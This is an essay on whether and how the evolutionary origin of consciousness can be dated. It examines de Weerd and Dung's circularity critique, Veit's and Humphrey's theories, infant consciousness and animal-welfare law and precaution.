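In *How to Live in the Moment*, de Weerd and Dung (2025) explain how a date for the first conscious animal is circular when its only support is the theory it came from. Suppose you think consciousness needs a certain kind of brain, and fossils and family trees suggest that such brains first appeared at time t. You conclude that consciousness began at t. You can't then count the match between your theory and t as further support, because you used the theory to get t.

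Independent evidence that consciousness began at t would support the theory, and independent evidence for another date would count against it. De Weerd and Dung consider three possible sources: fossils, ancient tools, and reasoning about what would have helped animals survive. They argue that we can't learn anything about consciousness from these unless we already have some idea of what it does. For example, a fossil skull may show that a brain grew, but this matters only if brains of that size or shape have something to do with experience. To find that out, researchers have to study living people, who can say what they experience, and living animals.

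De Weerd and Dung aren't relying on the general puzzle that any behaviour might occur without feeling. They assume that consciousness evolved because it does something, and that experiments can discover what. These experiments also need assumptions, but weaker ones, such as that people can usually report what they are conscious of. (Even this causes trouble with blindsight, where Ian Phillips and his critics disagree about how far to trust a patient's denial.)

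### Veit's Cambrian argument

De Weerd and Dung mainly criticise Walter Veit, who thinks good and bad feelings evolved in the Cambrian to help animals choose between many possible actions. They grant that Cambrian animals needed some way to compare their options, but not that the comparison had to be felt. Veit admits that unfelt evaluation could have worked but thinks felt evaluation was more efficient and easier to evolve. De Weerd and Dung reply that he gives no evidence for this. They suggest evidence that would help, such as a finding that a brain mechanism for weighing options behaves differently when people see something consciously than when they see it unconsciously.

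They find the same gap in a test that Veit proposes. He says an animal with rich senses and hardly any ability to evaluate things would count against his theory, because it would have sensory experience without good or bad feelings. But such an animal might sense a great deal without experiencing any of it, and then it would not count against his theory.

De Weerd repeated the challenge in a solo paper, *As Above, so Below?* (2025). Veit calls it a straw man in his reply, *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*. He says that biologists who study how eyes evolved draw freely on experiments with human eyes, and nobody thinks this makes their work less evolutionary. He wants to use evidence from humans too, with facts about ancient animals as an extra constraint. He adds that human evidence becomes a worse guide the more distantly an animal is related to us.

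These are fair points, but nobody can check an animal for experiences as they can for eyes, which some fossils preserve. Veit's reply shows that he doesn't ignore living humans, but it doesn't explain how evidence from the Cambrian could show whether evaluation was felt. He leaves that objection to another article.

De Weerd and Dung think some accounts of how consciousness evolved don't have this problem. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka start from features that researchers already associate with consciousness, find a kind of learning that requires them all, and only then ask when it evolved. Peter Godfrey-Smith traces how senses and evaluation became more complex, and describes three ways to interpret the result. Experience may have grown along with complexity, begun once complexity passed a threshold, or arrived late with some special kind of processing. We can't use the tree of life to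 choose between these, so we have to choose on other grounds and then work out the date from that choice.

### What Humphrey takes from the living and from the past

De Weerd and Dung mention Nicholas Humphrey only briefly. They list him among those who may rely too heavily on evolutionary reasoning, but say that deciding whether he does would take a detailed study. They also use his ideas against Veit. In Humphrey's story, consciousness helps animals understand their own minds and therefore the minds of others. That sounds as plausible as Veit's, but it would make self-awareness, rather than good and bad feelings, fundamental. If two incompatible stories both sound plausible, we need something besides plausibility to choose between them.

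Humphrey's case draws on several kinds of evidence:

| What he relies on | Where it comes from | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Living people and monkeys | That an animal can see without feeling anything |
| Seeking sensations, a sense of self, understanding others | Living animals | Which animals feel, if these are the right signs |
| The steps from a wriggle to a feedback loop | A reconstruction of the past | That feeling could have evolved, at almost any date |
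| Faster nerves at higher temperatures | Living animals | That warm brains work faster |
| Warm blood about 200 million years ago | Fossils | When feeling began, but only if it depended on warm blood |

Humphrey draws on blindsight and behaviour, the kinds of evidence de Weerd and Dung recommend. They even say that if consciousness turned out to need the cortex, this would be evidence that it evolved late. So Humphrey's argument isn't simply circular. But his list of sentient animals has to rest on blindsight and behaviour, because the reconstruction of the past doesn't show which animals feel.

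### Is the match with warm blood evidence?

The animals on Humphrey's list are also the main groups of warm-blooded animals, but this match doesn't strongly confirm his theory, because he brought in body temperature only decades after he proposed his mechanism. It would be strong confirmation if he had predicted it, for example by saying in 1992 that warm brains would contain a certain kind of loop, and someone had then found that loop in mice and pigeons but not in lizards.

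Someone who has decided that consciousness began with a particular group of animals can nearly always find an important change near that group's origin. The first vertebrates had new kinds of eyes and brains, and the first amniotes could breed away from water. Mammals and birds share large brains, great stamina and long care of their young, any of which could have triggered feeling.

Suppose Humphrey would have a 95% chance of finding a suitable trigger if his list of animals were right, and an 80% chance if it were wrong. Finding one should multiply the odds that the list is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who was 20% confident in the list would become about 23% confident. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a trigger is easy to find.

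The match also partly reflects how he chose the animals, since warm-blooded animals would do better on tests of play even if warmth had nothing to do with feeling. Linking warmth to feeling would require changing the temperature of a living brain, and researchers can already cool small areas of the cortex. If slight cooling stopped a monkey disliking red light but left it able to tell red from blue, Humphrey would have evidence that feeling depends on warmth in a way that perception doesn't.

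Fossils can still test his date in one respect. De Weerd and Dung say that a claim about a major change in consciousness around 200 million years ago would be hard to defend if brains and behaviour hadn't changed much then. Brains did change. In 2011 Timothy Rowe and colleagues scanned the skulls of two tiny early relatives of mammals from roughly that period, *Morganucodon* and *Hadrocodium*. Their brains were considerably larger for their body size than those of earlier animals in the same line, with much of the growth in areas that deal with smell. The skulls are compatible with feeling having begun then, as Humphrey could argue, or with it having become richer, as Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt could argue.

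### Other obstacles to a date

Veit writes that people say consciousness leaves "no fossil trace". Some fossils preserve traces of brains, though, and de Weerd and Dung mention an early Cambrian arthropod whose brain resembled those of modern arthropods. If crabs feel, this suggests that feeling in arthropods is more than 500 million years old; otherwise, the fossil is evidence only about the history of brains.

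A marker may also be older or younger than the experience it is meant to date. If an animal needs layered sensory maps to feel, but the maps aren't enough on their own, then feeling evolved no earlier than the maps and possibly much later. If any animal capable of open-ended learning must feel, but simpler animals can feel too, then feeling evolved no later than that kind of learning and possibly much earlier. A marker can fix a date only if it is both necessary and sufficient for feeling, and nobody has shown that any of the proposed markers is both.

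Even a perfect list of living sentient animals would leave a wide range of possible dates for the origin of feeling. If Humphrey's list is right and feeling evolved separately in mammals and birds, then in the mammal line it began between the split from reptiles, about 320 million years ago, and the last common ancestor of living mammals, roughly 180 million years ago. In the bird line, it began between the split from crocodilians, roughly 250 million years ago, and the last common ancestor of living birds, perhaps 100 million years ago. Humphrey's date of 200 million years ago falls within both ranges, but he needs the evolution of warm blood to justify choosing it.

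Similar abilities can also evolve separately, so finding feeling in two groups doesn't show that their common ancestor had it. Fitch and colleagues say that researchers can study separate origins rigorously only if they have a clear account of what consciousness does. De Weerd and Dung think such cases could then be very useful, because if two species feel but their common ancestor didn't, and feeling does the same job in both, that is some evidence that it always does that job. But the common ancestor of mammals and birds is extinct, so researchers would have to rely partly on lizards and turtles to find out whether it felt anything, and whether those animals feel is disputed.

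If experience developed gradually, there was no first conscious animal whose appearance could be dated. The philosopher François Kammerer goes further in the collection by Birch and colleagues, warning that research may never divide animals neatly into conscious and unconscious, because the concept of consciousness may not match any real division in nature. He would leave the question of which animals are conscious until the end of research on animal minds.

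### Newborn babies

Humphrey doesn't think every member of a sentient species feels. In the 2026 interview with Boag, he compares newborn babies to frogs or fish, because a newborn's brain doesn't yet have its myelin and so, he thinks, its cortex isn't working. In the Royal Society paper, he argues more cautiously that newborns in effect have blindsight.

His evidence is a 2021 study of infants' brains, in which Vaidehi Natu and colleagues found that V1 gains a great deal of myelin in the first six months. But according to the passage he quotes, V1 is also more developed at birth than other visual areas. And nerve fibres without myelin still carry signals, only more slowly, so a newborn's cortex may be active but slow.

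Research on newborns' vision gives him some support. In 1986 Oliver Braddick and colleagues looked for electrical responses to changes in the angle of stripes. These responses depend on the cortex, and the team found that they usually appeared only at about six weeks. But two years later, Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns one set of stripes until they lost interest. The babies then looked longer at stripes with a different slant, which suggests that some of the cortex was already helping them see.

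The evidence on pain is harder for Humphrey to explain. In 2015 Sezgi Goksan and colleagues scanned the brains of ten babies less than a week old while poking their feet with a blunt instrument. Of 20 brain regions that responded in adults, 18 also responded in the babies, including parts of the cortex. The cortex therefore reacts to such stimuli within days of birth, but this doesn't show that the babies felt pain, because Humphrey could say that the activity had not yet formed the right kind of loop.

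In 2023, Tim Bayne and colleagues reviewed research on infant consciousness and concluded that it probably begins by birth or soon after, and perhaps in late pregnancy. They relied on signs such as attention, the ability to combine information from different senses, and connections between distant parts of the brain. Humphrey cites this review as an example of the view he rejects. He could accept much of its evidence as showing cognitive consciousness, but that would make newborns conscious in the way he thinks frogs are.

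His claim about newborns also conflicts with his account of qualiaphilia, the drive to seek sensations for their own sake. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that this drive starts at birth, but a baby that feels nothing can't have it. He could say that it starts a few months later, but he would then have to explain what newborns are doing when they explore.

Humphrey suggests that babies repeat the history of their species, passing from blindsight to felt vision. The idea that development repeats evolution was popular in the nineteenth century, but biologists have abandoned it as a general rule. Even if newborns felt nothing, we would learn little about frogs from this, because a newborn's brain is an unfinished mammalian brain and an adult frog's brain is fully developed.

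### Machines

A machine has no place on the tree of life, so we can't use a date to judge whether it feels. On The Jim Rutt Show, Humphrey says that present machines don't feel, and he treats giving them feeling as an engineering problem. His theory implies that someone could solve it by building the right kind of feedback loop and a subject able to read it. A global workspace wouldn't be enough. He expects feeling to be all or nothing in machines too, so he doesn't look for faint traces of it in present machines.

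Understanding other minds is one of the signs of feeling that Humphrey looks for in animals. But he allows that a machine might have this ability without feeling anything, so it couldn't count as a sign of feeling in a machine.

### Two ways to be wrong

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with drugs that stopped them moving but with little or no pain relief. Some doctors doubted that babies could feel pain, and many feared that strong anaesthetics would kill them. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial with 16 premature babies who needed heart surgery. Eight received the painkiller fentanyl as well as the usual drugs. The other eight had much stronger hormonal signs of stress and more complications afterwards. The trial couldn't prove that the babies felt pain, but it showed that they did better with the painkiller.

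If Humphrey is right, people who try to spare lobsters and fish from pain achieve nothing for those animals and could have spent the money and effort on pigs or chickens. If he is wrong and people act on his view, they may cause suffering to a huge number of animals. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed about 124 billion fish in 2019. Even if the chance that fish feel were only 10%, the expected number of feeling animals killed would be about 12 billion, several times the number of pigs that people slaughter each year.

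The stakes may be larger still for invertebrates, which make up 95% of animal species according to the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023). LSE describes people beating octopuses to death, boiling lobsters alive and killing beetles slowly with pesticides, and asks whether these acts are any worse than leaving a pebble in a hot car.

Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that felt consciousness seems to carry moral weight. An animal or machine with only cognitive consciousness would be interesting to deal with, but he doesn't think we would owe it rights. In the collection by Birch and colleagues, the biologist Donald Broom argues instead that we should consider the welfare of all animals, because even those without feelings can cope well or badly with their surroundings. But he adds that only animals that can feel pain need pain relief, so Humphrey's question of which animals have feelings would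 still matter to him.

Fitch and colleagues note that people tend to protect animals according to how similar they seem to humans. Mammals get more protection than birds, and fish get very little. Humphrey also limits consciousness to mammals and birds, the animals people find easiest to sympathise with. He may be right, but this bias is a reason to be suspicious of a theory that would let us go on treating fish as we already do.

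### What governments and scientists have done

In 2012 a group of scientists signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. Birch and colleagues report that the signatories attributed the brain structures needed for conscious experience to all mammals and birds and to many other creatures, including octopuses. The philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo initiated the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which followed in April 2024. Its signatories found strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They held that it would be irresponsible to ignore this possibility when making decisions that affect these animals.

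Humphrey agrees with the signatories about mammals and birds. He could also agree that a frog might feel, since he says only that it probably doesn't. The signatories ask people to act on the possibility that an animal feels, so evidence that frogs probably feel nothing wouldn't refute the declaration.

Britain had already passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in 2022. Its *Supplementary and general* part defines "animal" as any vertebrate except humans, any cephalopod and any decapod crustacean (such as a crab or lobster). Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. The Act covers crabs, lobsters and octopuses because of a report that Birch's group wrote for the government in 2021. In *The science of feeling*, Birch (2022) explains that the group reviewed more than 300 studies, and he calls for bans on removing crabs' claws and on boiling animals alive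 without stunning them first.

The 2022 Act set up the Animal Sentience Committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. It doesn't make hurting a lobster a crime. The Animal Welfare Act of 2006 does punish people for causing unnecessary suffering, but it still leaves out crabs and octopuses, as the campaign group Crustacean Compassion complains in *Join the #PodSquad*. The committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*, updated in April 2026, deals with this kind of mismatch between laws. The committee says that the list of animals in the 2022 Act may expand, but the government doesn't have to respond to its opinion.

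Washington State and California have banned octopus farming, and LSE says the 2021 report contributed to both bans. In December 2025 the British government said boiling lobsters alive was unacceptable. In the campaigning newsletter *Boiling Lobsters Was Never The Problem*, HERBIVORE CLUB (2025) called this a ban and objected that it would only change how lobsters die. A wider review of how people catch and handle crabs and lobsters hasn't started. The Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises the government, still listed it as a future project in November.

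### Birch's case for precaution

Birch (2017) applies the precautionary principle, which people more often use for environmental risks, to animal sentience. If a practice might seriously harm animals, he argues, governments shouldn't put off cost-effective ways of preventing the harm just because scientists are unsure whether the animals are sentient. He thinks the law should protect a whole order, a large group such as the decapods, once good experiments have found at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species.

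Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, accepts a suggestion that the law could also extend protection to related orders. De Weerd and Dung allow this kind of inference from the tree of life because it starts from evidence about living animals. It still assumes that close relatives are alike, which would sometimes be wrong if animals often gained or lost feeling as they evolved.

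The argument for precaution can be written as an inequality. Let p be the probability that an animal feels, H the harm a measure would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when p × H is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/H. If a lobster's pain in boiling water would be 50 times as bad as the cost of stunning it first, stunning is worthwhile when the chance that lobsters feel pain is above 2%.

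Without limits, this reasoning could justify protecting almost anything, since even a tiny chance that plants feel would matter if there were enough plants. Birch's requirement for a credible sign is meant to prevent this, but it may be too weak for insects. If lawmakers accepted one sign of sentience in bumblebees, they would also have to protect ants and wasps, which belong to the same order. Protecting crops and houses would then be much harder, so a great deal would depend on which measures count as cost-effective.

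Humphrey objects more to the evidence than to precaution. He complains to Boag that theorists have become "increasingly promiscuous" in attributing consciousness to animals, even to snails. In the Royal Society paper, he says that many philosophers are sure lobsters are conscious, and cites the 2021 report. But that report graded its confidence for each group of animals rather than claiming certainty. If Humphrey is right that the important signs are playing, seeking sensations and having a sense of self, then guarding a wound isn't a credible sign, and Birch's rule would protect far fewer animals.

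Humphrey would have to be very sure that lobsters feel nothing to oppose a cheap measure such as stunning them. He calls his view a hunch, and hardly anyone would claim to be 98% sure of a hunch. He could therefore support stunning lobsters while still thinking they probably feel nothing.
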